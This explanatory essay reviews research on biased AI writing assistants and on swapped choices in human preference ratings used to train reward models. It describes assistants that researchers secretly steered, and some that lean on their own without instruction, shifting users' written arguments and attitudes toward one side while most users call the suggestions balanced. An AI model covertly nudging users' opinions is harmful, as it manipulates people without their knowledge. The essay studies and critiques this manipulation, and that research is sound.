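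The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. When a participant stopped typing for 0.75 seconds, the software sent her text to the model. About 1.5 seconds after she stopped typing, a suggestion of at least two sentences began to appear letter by letter. She could accept it one word at a time, request another, or ignore it.

GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so the researchers steered it by adding instructions to that text that participants could not see. At the start they inserted a request to explain why social media is good for society (or bad, for the other group). When a participant argued strongly for the opposite side, the model continued her argument despite this request. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before her latest sentence, asking for one more sentence in support of the chosen side. Raters judged that 86% of the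 complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% of its completions of sentences that participants had begun.

#### Effects on the posts

A separate group of 500 people judged whether the sentences in the posts described social media as good or bad for society. In the control group, 28% of sentences were favourable and 38% were critical. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the supportive assistant were 2.04 times more likely than the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from logistic regression, which normally compares odds, so the share of favourable sentences probably didn't double. Doubling the odds would raise that share from 28% to about 44%.

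Most participants did not simply accept whatever the assistant suggested, even though they were paid, which gave them a reason to finish quickly, and accepting suggestions saved typing. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The rest were a mixture, usually started by the participant and finished by the assistant. About one person in four accepted nothing, and one in ten took more than three quarters of their post from the assistant.

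The researchers also compared fast and slow writers. They scored each sentence 1 if it supported social media, −1 if it criticised it and 0 otherwise. On average, the assistant moved posts by 0.29 towards its side. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Haste therefore seems to explain some of the effect on the posts, but not all of it. The test is imperfect because accepting suggestions makes writing faster, so some people may have finished early because they accepted so many, not because they were in a hurry.

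#### Effects on attitudes

The attitude survey is better evidence that convenience doesn't fully explain the effect, because participants had no suggestions to accept while answering it. The researchers asked them whether, overall, they would say social media is good for society. They did not put this question straight after the writing task, so that its purpose would be less obvious.

In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society and 33% said that it is not. With the supportive assistant, 45% said it is good. If we take this ten-point difference at face value, the assistant led at least one person in ten to endorse social media when they otherwise would not have. The supportive assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to make the average person in that group more favourable to social media than about 59% of the control group. The critical assistant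 shifted attitudes by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

The posts shifted by half a standard deviation, more than twice as much as the attitudes. Measurement may explain some of this gap, since a single survey question is a cruder measure than a post of five or more sentences. But many posts may also have been more one-sided than their writers' opinions.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of the experiment to ask participants what they had thought before the writing task, because stating an opinion beforehand might have made people feel committed to it. These remembered opinions also shifted, by 0.14 standard deviations. Chance differences between the groups could have contributed, but people also tend to remember their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was, as the essay writers in Bem and McConnell's 1970 experiment did. The remembered opinions therefore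 don't reliably show who agreed with the assistant from the start.

#### How many people noticed

This uncertainty affects the results on awareness, because the researchers used the remembered opinions to group people by whether they agreed with the assistant. Only 10% of those who agreed with it noticed that its suggestions were imbalanced. Of those who disagreed, 30% noticed, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. When asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, 34% of those who agreed with it said it had, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed.

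A single question covered both whether the suggestions were sensible and whether they were balanced. A participant who found them sensible but one-sided had no clear way to say so, and some who called them balanced may have meant only that they were sensible. The study also had no even-handed assistant for comparison.

Most of the people who said the assistant had not influenced them may also have been right, because the average shift of a fifth of a standard deviation could come from a minority who changed their minds. As few as 10% of people may have changed their attitude, and between 20% and 34% reported an influence, so everyone who changed could be among those who reported it. The experiment shows that most people called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, but it does not show that the people whose attitudes changed were unaware of the influence.

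Participants might also have guessed the purpose and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked what the experiment was about, only about 14% mentioned that it might concern the assistant's effect on opinions.

### Five more issues and an earlier measurement

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, extended the method to other issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data, so they had less freedom to pick the most striking analysis. Four of the six authors had also worked on the social media experiment. The table follows Dolan's (2026) account in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

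| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Issue | Standardised testing in education | Death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Assistant's side | For testing | Liberal or conservative, depending on the issue |
| Other conditions | No assistant, or a list of arguments to read | No assistant, a warning before writing, or a disclosure afterwards |
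| Attitudes measured | After writing | Weeks before writing and again afterwards |

Participants wrote a short essay while suggestions of about 24 words appeared on the screen. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that it should be, because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

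Afterwards, participants gave their position on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes) and answered questions on unrelated topics. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its side than people who had written alone. In the second, people with the assistant moved from their earlier position towards its side, while the control group did not. Neither Dolan nor Science News gives a margin of error for the shift. About three quarters of people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and Dolan reports that most denied that it had influenced their thinking.

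An average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved by one point, or that one in eight moved from one end of the scale to the other. The earlier measurement records how each person's answer changed, and Dolan writes that it let the researchers track exactly how much an individual's attitude shifted. But people often answer the same question a little differently a few weeks later. Only the comparison between groups separates the assistant's average effect from these ordinary changes, and it can't show the effect on any one person.

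Still, the earlier measurement is better than asking people to remember what they used to think. It also avoids most of the problem that worried Jakesch and colleagues, because people are less likely to feel bound by a view they stated weeks ago than by one they stated a minute ago.

### Writing with the arguments or only reading them

To test whether an assistant changes opinions only by telling people things they had not considered, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had one group in their first experiment read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments and then write without help. This group's opinions shifted less than those of participants who used the assistant. The researchers conclude that the influence comes partly from people working the biased viewpoints into their own writing.

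The comparison shows that the way people receive the arguments matters, but it doesn't isolate the act of writing. Suggestions arrive one at a time, continue what the writer has just typed, and appear where she is looking. A list of arguments for one side is easier to skim and looks more like an attempt to persuade. Researchers could better isolate the effect of writing by showing people the same suggestions as they write but preventing some of them from accepting any.

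About 30% of participants accepted no suggestions, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. But the lead author, Williams-Ceci, told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which may mean only that the average shifted with them included. If this group's attitudes did shift, people can be influenced without accepting suggestions, though these participants may still have used the suggested ideas in their own words.

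People who accept no suggestions are not a random sample. In the social media experiment, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started out further from the assistant's side than average, and comparing them with the whole control group would make the shift look smaller than it was.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, help explain how writers take up an idea without accepting the suggested words. They analysed 1,291 of the original social media sessions along with new interviews, so their results are not an independent replication of the shift in attitudes.

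### Warnings and disclosure

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. The researchers expected the warning to help, since similar measures have had some success against misinformation. Neither the warning nor the disclosure reduced the shift in participants' attitudes.

Dolan reports that the warning explicitly told people the tool was biased, whereas Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A general notice would be easier to ignore. The researchers also divided 1,097 people among several conditions, so they could have missed a partial reduction in the tool's influence. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the warning didn't "reliably" reduce that influence, so it may have had a small benefit.

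In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of warning on 669 people. Each participant wrote a paragraph about a political issue, received a version written by an AI model, and edited it until it reflected their opinion. Some had to acknowledge a notice before editing and again before choosing between their own paragraph and the AI version. The notice described unwelcome effects of AI, such as making opinions seem more extreme, welcome effects, such as making writing clearer, or both, depending on the group. None of the notices clearly changed how often people edited the AI version or how often they preferred it to their own.

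Warnings can work better when the persuasion is open. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception discussed it with ChatGPT, which was instructed to change their minds truthfully. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who had seen no message beforehand. It fell by 0.86 points among those who first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party and saw a photograph of the head of OpenAI with one of that party's politicians. This warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), more than a message about bias in general did.

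The participants who read the strong message also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. Someone using autocomplete has nobody to argue with and has to decide whether she agrees with a sentence in her own essay. A warning is of little use if the sentence seems reasonable to her. Unlike a neutral warning, a message that links a chatbot to a political opponent also gives people a motive to resist. Even so, almost three quarters of the chatbot's effect remained with the strongest message.

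If a person's opinion shifts even though she has read a warning about the intervention, her endorsement is not manufactured in the full sense, though she may not realise that the assistant changed her opinion. These experiments cannot measure everything that determines whether an opinion she still holds after disclosure is her own.

### What moved people's answers

Some participants may have answered the survey to match what they had just written, without changing their minds. In all three experiments, people gave their final answers in the same session as the writing task. Unrelated questions make the purpose harder to guess, but participants still remember what they wrote. Measuring their opinions before the task can show that an answer changed, but not why.

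The disclosure is some evidence against this explanation, because participants who felt awkward about contradicting their essays could now blame the assistant. But some may not have done so, since the disclosure came straight after the task. As with the altered political answers, a later, seemingly unrelated survey would be a better test.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. She mentioned cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning as possible explanations. Researchers have also used the first two to explain the effects of choice blindness. In biased scanning, writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and the writer then bases her answer on what she recalls most easily.

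The disclosure result fits biased scanning somewhat better than self-perception. Disclosure should weaken an opinion that writers inferred from their essay, but they would still remember the arguments. This evidence is only suggestive, because participants may not have believed that the tool had affected their essay.

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information fully explains their results, because posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence, and they would have expected convincing arguments to change people's minds gradually. This is weak evidence, because a single good point can persuade someone at once. Suggestions also appeared from the beginning, so the first sentences would lean towards the assistant's side even if people's opinions changed later.

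If an assistant reminds a writer of a real benefit of social media and she gives it more weight, she may be responding sensibly. None of the experiments measured whether people changed their views because an argument was good. But even if every suggestion was reasonable, two groups in the social media experiment that started out alike moved in opposite directions because they were randomly assigned to see arguments for opposite sides.

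#### How long the shift lasts

Neither team measured attitudes after the day of the experiment. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they found was probably temporary, and they later sent participants an explanation with a link to a balanced overview of the topic. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, the effect of altering participants' political answers had fallen by about half after a week. Opinions formed with an assistant could fade in the same way, or repeated use could renew them.

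Mor Naaman, an author of both papers, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. For an assistant to do that, its effect on attitudes would have to last until the election and change people's votes. Neither paper measured votes, and in the Argentine and American experiments, altering people's political answers had little or no effect on which candidate they preferred.

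### Assistants without hidden instructions

All these assistants had instructions to favour one side. Jakesch and colleagues chose strong steering to find out whether a language model could shift opinions, and they expect most commercial assistants to be less clearly one-sided. But their participants used the assistant only once, while real users may use the same product every day. The experiments therefore cannot show how much an ordinary product shifts opinions, or in which direction.

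Such a product could favour a side without anyone intending it. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, looked for this before Sweden's 2026 election. They gave six recent models the same writing tasks in Swedish, combining 107 policy proposals with 77 kinds of request, such as an essay or a blog post. They worded each request neutrally, positively and negatively, and collected 148,302 responses. Every model was closest to the Social Democrats, but after correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. The researchers conclude that no model clearly preferred a party and that the side a model took depended on the issue and the task.

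That is partly reassuring, because none of these models is likely to push users towards the same party on every subject. But an assistant that favours no party overall could still influence someone who asks about a single issue. Grok, for example, differed most from the other models on topics such as migration, crime and gender.

Models can also add a slant when they edit. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports tests in which a model improved people's posts. The edited posts were more favourable on every topic except atheism, where they were less favourable. Other models produced broadly similar results, despite instructions to preserve the meaning. The slant correlated only moderately (.41) with the opinion a model expressed when asked directly. On atheism, models expressed positive opinions but tended to make posts more negative. A developer therefore could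 not reliably predict how a model would affect users' posts by asking for its opinion.

AI help sometimes weakens the opinion in a text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of a language model raised the proportion of essays that took neither side by 68.9%. In Röttger and colleagues' study, by contrast, readers judged writers' opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI had helped. The tasks may explain the difference, since the models in that study received the writer's own rating, notes or paragraph and so had a definite position to strengthen.

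The 1,501 British adults in Röttger and colleagues' main experiment wrote their own paragraph before they saw the AI version. They still preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows the original idea is his. Writing first may protect his opinion, but these results suggest that it won't necessarily stop people from endorsing text that makes their opinion look more extreme than it is. Röttger and colleagues did not test whether the writers' opinions also changed.

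#### Summaries of history

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) measured people's opinions after they read text from a model that had not been told to favour a side. The experiment involved reading rather than writing. The researchers had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Some participants read Wikipedia's version, and others read a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For some summaries, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher; they deliberately gave others a liberal or conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate. After each account, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

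The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no requested slant | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The ordinary summary moved opinions about as far as the conservative one and half as far as the liberal one. Shu and colleagues describe the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a move from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one, which overstates a change of a tenth of a point. They found no clear effect of the ordinary summary when they analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was none. The overall effect may still be real, since smaller groups give less precise estimates, but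 the evidence for it is weaker than for the effect of the liberal summary, which appeared in all three groups.

Wikipedia is also not a neutral standard. In the experiment, GPT-4o's summaries left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, and the same gap would appear if Wikipedia's accounts leaned conservative. Shu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, but they measured readers' opinions on only two events.

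## How writers take up an assistant's ideas: interviews and keystroke logs

The randomised experiments measured what people wrote and thought after using an assistant, but not how its ideas got into their writing. To study this, Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant and traced ideas through the logs of 1,291 sessions from the social media experiment. Writers spent much of their time judging suggestions and often built their own arguments on them, but those interviewed mostly felt in full control of the text.

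### Replaying a session with its writer

The interviewees, who lived in the United States or Britain, did the same writing task as in the social media experiment, with much the same assistant. The researchers randomly set the assistant to praise or criticise social media for each interviewee.

Right after the session, each participant joined a video call and watched a replay of it. The replay showed their text as they wrote it, the suggestions as they appeared, and the words they accepted. The interviewer paused it at moments such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what they had been thinking and planning to write. The researchers revealed the assistant's slant only after the interview.

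A replay reminds people of what they did, but they may still misremember what they were thinking. The interviewer told participants that they didn't need to justify their decisions, which avoids part of the problem that Nisbett and Wilson described. But the interview guide also included the question "Why did you accept this suggestion?" and a request to compare a suggestion with the sentence they wrote next. Such questions could lead participants to make up a reason, or to see a connection that hadn't influenced them at the time.

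### Reactive writing

In Linda Flower and John Hayes's classic 1981 account of writing, a writer begins by searching her memory for ideas and then puts them into words. Bhat and colleagues observed writers who instead began by responding to an idea on the screen, which they call reactive writing. A suggestion interrupts the writer while she is still thinking. She decides whether she agrees with it, then adapts it or adds to it.

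The session of one participant, P7, followed this sequence. P7 had meant to write that social media helps people with particular interests, such as hobbies or philosophical debates, find each other. As P7 started typing, the assistant began supplying text along similar lines. Another participant, P6, described such an interruption: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

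P7 accepted some sentences that P7 would not have written because, P7 said, they "didn't contradict what I was going to say", which is a lower standard than agreement. But P7 rejected one suggestion because P7 wanted to make the point in different words. P7 also cut "overall" from the suggested claim that "overall, social media is good for society", being unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The cut softened the claim but kept its main idea.

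P7 found the accepted sentences rather generic, so P7 added an explanation of how social media connects people around the world and described a personal experience. "I wanted to elaborate on 'why' I said it," P7 said. Participants in the moral survey also gave reasons for a position they had not chosen, but P7 knew that the sentences came from the assistant and had agreed to use them.

When the interviewer asked about the assistant's influence, P7 didn't think there had been any, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Rejecting some suggestions shows that P7 was using judgement, but the others could still have had an effect. P7 had already planned to praise social media, so the assistant didn't change P7's side, but it may have changed which benefits P7 wrote about. Nobody can know what P7 would have written alone.

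Rejected suggestions could also affect the text. P9 turned one down but wanted to put a personal "spin" on the same idea. P12 disagreed with a suggestion, so wrote about the same topic from the other side. This helps explain how an assistant can influence people who accept none of its words. But someone who argues against a suggestion has not moved towards the assistant's side, so these cases are better evidence of influence on topics than on opinions.

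Three of the 19 participants found the assistant mainly intrusive. P6, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing. P5 noticed how positive the suggestions were and decided not to rely on them, but still wrote replies to some of the assistant's points.

### Following ideas through the logs

The logs from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues record what each person typed, what the assistant suggested and which words the person accepted. To trace an idea from a suggestion to the finished post, Bhat and colleagues needed a way to tell when two pieces of text were about the same thing:

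1. They had a language model name the topics in a sample of sentences from the posts and the suggestions. This produced several thousand topics, which software sorted into 40 groups and two researchers reduced to 20, such as privacy, mental health, and addiction and distraction.
2. They divided each session at the writer's pauses. A second model split the text between pauses, and the suggestions that followed, into short pieces and matched these to the 20 topics.
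3. They compared the topics each person had seen in suggestions with the topics in that person's post. They then repeated the comparison using only words the person had typed, leaving out those accepted from the assistant.

The researchers checked samples of the labels by hand but report no error rate. The topics are also so broad that two people writing about the same one, such as mental health, may make opposite points. A matching topic therefore doesn't show that the writer adopted the assistant's view.

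| Relationship between suggestions and posts | Whole post | Words the person typed |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion on it, compared with none | 3.97 times higher | 1.65 times higher |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Variation in topics' share of the text that their share of suggestions accounts for | 85% | 51% |

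If 20% of people who saw no suggestion about privacy wrote about it, odds 3.97 times as high would mean that about 50% of those who saw such a suggestion wrote about it. Odds 1.65 times as high would raise 20% to about 29%. The second row implies that people typed a little under half of the extra words themselves.

The second column excludes accepted words but still includes what the people who accepted them typed themselves. If a writer accepted a sentence about addiction and then added her own example, that example would be counted. The logs therefore show that suggested topics also appeared in what people typed themselves, but not how often a suggested topic reappeared when the writer had accepted no text about it. The evidence for that comes from interviews such as those with P9 and P12. Bhat and colleagues could have tested this by repeating the analysis on the quarter of participants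 who accepted no suggestions.

The figures also don't measure how much the suggestions influenced what people wrote. GPT-3 tends to continue what a writer has just typed, so somebody who begins a sentence about bullying is likely to see a suggestion about bullying. Some topics also readily occur to almost anyone discussing social media, and these would be common in both suggestions and posts even if nobody read the suggestions. The calculations in the table don't adjust for either possibility, and Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

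Comparing the groups gives firmer evidence, because Jakesch and colleagues had assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, while people with the supportive one wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. Writers' own plans or the popularity of a topic would not explain these differences. However, Bhat and colleagues removed incomplete or unusual sessions, which excluded about 17% of the people with an assistant but only 9% of those without. These exclusions may have left the groups slightly less alike than random assignment had made them.

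They also mapped the sentences, placing similar ones close together, and concluded that people with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics. Such maps distort distances, and the researchers report no separate measure of range, so this conclusion is less certain than their finding that the topics differed.

#### Time spent on suggestions

If people had simply let the assistant write for them, they should have finished much sooner. They accepted about 31% of their text on average, yet took about 249 seconds, compared with 269 for people writing alone, a saving of only 7.5%. (The statistics reported with these times imply about 1,515 sessions instead of 1,291, so they may come from a different version of the data.)

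Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds of a typical assisted session. Everyone pauses while writing, so the researchers calculated how long suggestions would have been visible if the people who wrote alone had been using the assistant, and got 72 seconds. They conclude that people spent at least the other 37 to 42 seconds evaluating suggestions. But the assistant revealed its text letter by letter, and writers accepted it word by word, so they may have spent some of this time waiting and pressing keys. The figures are consistent with the interviewees' accounts of being interrupted, but they don't measure what anyone was thinking.

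### Sincere approval of a one-sided selection

The interviewees felt in control mostly because they could reject or change anything they disliked. P2 noticed that they had moved away from a neutral stance and was comfortable with that, saying, "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back."

P15 had planned to write "more on the positives" of social media, but the critical assistant suggested points about fake news, mental health and harassment. P15 accepted them because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". P15 may well have been right about each point, but the resulting text was more critical than P15 had planned, and the assistant had not offered a comparable list of benefits for P15 to judge.

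To take an invented example, suppose a woman is writing to her council about closing the main street to cars. There are ten points she would accept if somebody put them to her. Five favour closure:

- cleaner air
- less noise
- safer crossings
- room for café tables
- a more pleasant walk to the shops

The other five count against it:

- longer bus journeys
- difficulty for disabled visitors
- awkward deliveries
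- more traffic on nearby streets
- lost trade from drivers

Her assistant shows her four of the points in favour of closing the street. She considers each one, agrees with it and adds an example from her own life. Her letter now contains four reasons for closure and none against. If she had thought of four of the ten points at random, the chance of all four favouring closure would have been 1 in 42, and the most likely result would have been two on each side.

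She approved every point sincerely, and no single approval was manufactured, because she would have agreed with that point whoever raised it. But her endorsement of closure is manufactured if she ends the letter by supporting it, would not have done so after considering all ten points, and doesn't know that the assistant favours one side. Being able to reject suggestions doesn't prevent this, because removing a point she dislikes won't bring the other six to mind.

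The selection was less strict in the experiment than in this example, because people also wrote a good deal from memory. If the woman remembers the buses and the deliveries unprompted, her letter will have four points on one side and two on the other. She may also keep her original opinion despite what she has written. We can't tell from the interviews and logs how often opinions follow the text, because the interviews had no comparison group and the log analysis measured topics rather than opinions. The evidence that opinions move on average comes from the randomised experiments.

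Bhat and colleagues compare this kind of influence to agenda-setting, the theory that news organisations influence what people think about more than what they think. Their interviews suggest that they go too far in writing that participants "only accepted ideas they agreed with". P7 accepted sentences that merely didn't harm the argument. P1 and P2 came to trust the assistant and began to accept sentences without reading them to the end. P5 accepted a few to see how the system worked, intending to delete them. The log would record these approvals in the same way as those that participants had carefully considered.

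It is uncertain how far these findings apply to ordinary products. The researchers slanted the assistant on purpose, it interrupted often, it ran on a model now several generations old, and everyone wrote about the same topic. An assistant that offered good points on both sides could interrupt people just as much without pushing them in one direction. It might remind the woman of the disabled visitors she had forgotten. Bhat and colleagues suggest using inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is clear, and showing ideas that could change that direction in a sidebar with several alternatives, but they did not test whether this would help.

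### Approving a paragraph that overstates an opinion

Röttger and colleagues used newer models (three leading ones from 2025) and a wider range of topics (100 British political propositions). They tested whether people correct text that misrepresents them, but didn't study reactive writing, since participants had already written their own paragraph. When asked to edit the AI version, participants changed it in only 23% of cases, usually by very little.

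Readers judged features of each writer, such as how confident the writer was, and the researchers compared these judgements with what the writers had said about themselves. The judgements were less accurate when readers saw the AI-assisted paragraph. This suggests that people often approve text that gives others a false impression of them, although it is not direct proof that the text was wrong, because a reader can misjudge an accurate paragraph. Writers did not always want the impression the text gave. When asked whether they would accept AI making their political stance look more extreme, they gave an average of 35 on a scale where 0 was strong disagreement and 50 was ambivalence.

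In a further experiment with 769 writers, the researchers tried to make the paragraphs more faithful. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not clearly help. They then had it produce several drafts and used software to pick the one that readers were likely to find closest in extremity to the writer's own text. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4 on a 100-point scale, but writers preferred the paragraphs to their own in 49% of cases, compared with 59% without the correction. The chosen drafts also made writers seem less clear, confident and knowledgeable, which probably explains why people liked them less.

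## Swapped choices in the human ratings used to train AI

People who rate AI responses also endorse text they didn't write, and developers train models on their choices. In the preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when a researcher swaps their choices, and found that they missed 91% of the swaps. Wu also gave the rating task to language models and trained reward models on deliberately wrong labels. He concluded that training on human preferences has a flaw that the usual checks don't reveal. The swaps are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they didn't change the labels.

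### How a choice becomes a score

A reward model gives a score to each of the two responses that a rater compares. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer one to the other. Developers train the reward model by reducing this loss, averaged over all the labels:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

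Here x is the request, y⁺ is the response the rater chose, y⁻ is the one she rejected, and r(x, y) is the score of response y. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If both responses have the same score, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and it changes the scores most when the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one.

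The formula predicts probabilities, so it allows for some inconsistency. But it can't distinguish a label that reflects a preference from one that doesn't.

### Fifty raters and 200 swaps

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations and preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. On half of the trials, after the rater had picked a response, a new page showed only one of the two responses, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked the rater to justify the choice. On four of these trials, the page showed the response the rater had rejected.

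Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%). The interval assumes the swaps were independent, but each rater had four, so the true uncertainty is a little greater. Eleven raters objected at least once. Another nine never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire at the end.

Raters reported 9% of the swaps, which is close to the 13% in the face experiment, but Wu used a stricter definition of noticing. He counted a swap as noticed only if the rater explicitly said that the response on the page was not the one she had chosen, so a rater who only criticised the response she had supposedly preferred did not count as noticing.

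Wu then had language models compare each justification with both responses:

| What the rater wrote | Justifications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Reasons too vague to fit either one in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

One of the 42 involved two answers to the question of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The rater chose the answer that said Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky and people came to associate it with the Devil. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The rater praised this answer as "specific and accurate" for saying how bright the object is. This looks like confabulation, because the answer the rater had chosen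 didn't compare Venus's brightness with that of the moon and the sun.

Wu's coding labels all 182 unreported swaps as confabulated, but only 42 of them are good evidence of confabulation. Another 69 justifications fit the original choice, and most people in the financial experiment likewise kept defending their first preference. Wu calls these 69 the first evidence of implicit detection in a text-based experiment. A simpler explanation is that some raters didn't reread the response. They had just compared the two, so they could have written their reasons from memory.

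The division between categories is also a little uncertain. Wu reports a manual check of all the classifications, but language models then rechecked only the justifications that seemed to fit the response on the page. They reclassified 13 of these, so a similar check might have changed the other categories too.

Many of the raters may not have had a strong preference. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found that HH-RLHF contains many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, another popular dataset. Wu excluded pairs only if the two texts were almost identical. A rater comparing two similar answers to a stranger's question could easily miss the swap or not care enough to mention it.

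### What an unreported swap implies about a label

Raters clicked on a response before the swapped page appeared, so the swap did not affect the accuracy of their labels. Wu infers "the resulting label instability" from the undetected swaps, but the experiment did not measure it. To measure it, he would have had to ask the raters to choose again.

The experiment does show that a justification can't confirm a label. Suppose a rating website mixes up two responses, stores the wrong one as the rater's choice and displays it while asking for her reasons. If raters reacted as they did in Wu's experiment, someone who read every justification could catch at most 44% of the errors, from the 18 objections and the 69 mismatched reasons. The 42 justifications in the third row would seem to confirm the false record, and the remaining 71 would fit either response. The reader would probably catch more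 errors if the website displayed the right response and stored the wrong one, because raters would be describing their real choice.

Wu mentions a scoring bug in the preference dataset UltraFeedback. Correcting it changed which response the ratings favoured in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release. But a language model produced these ratings, so the bug shows that preference data can contain errors, not that raters fail to notice them.

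Wu's figure also doesn't measure how many errors raters would catch if they tried. Nobody asked them to check the page, and many professional rating tools keep both responses on the screen. Wu acknowledges this difference and adds that asking for a justification could make people more or less likely to notice a swap.

#### Whether silent noticing matters for training

Some raters may have noticed the swap and said nothing, as many of Grassi and colleagues' participants apparently did. Wu calls this "immaterial" for training because rating websites collect choices, not pupil measurements. He argues that a swap the rater doesn't object to corrupts the training data equally whether or not she noticed it.

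This is true if a website shows raters their recorded choice and treats silence as confirmation. A false record would then survive for the same reason in both cases. But in Wu's experiment neither kind of silence changed the label, because the original click was kept.

The right fix also depends on whether the rater noticed the swap. Raters who noticed the wrong response can correct it if the page has a button for reporting errors, but those who missed it need to see both responses again. Wu says that pressure to go along with the experimenter can't explain why raters say nothing, and cites Remington and colleagues' comparison of autistic and non-autistic people. That study was too small to rule out such pressure.

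Wu also argues that swaps may change preferences as well as hide them, citing the experiments in which people later favoured faces they had rejected. He didn't test whether this happened to his raters. They did not judge the same pair again, so it could have affected their later labels only by changing what they looked for in a response. For example, a rater who had just praised a list she never chose might start to prefer lists.

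### When raters judge the same thing twice

Repeated ratings test more directly whether labels are stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to questions they had earlier asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their original ratings. They preferred the same response in 51 cases (68%). They repeated 74% of the choices where they had rated one response much better, but only 59% of those where they had rated it slightly better. Some of the other 24 cases may have been ties the second time, not reversals. The researchers then tested their models only on the clear preferences.

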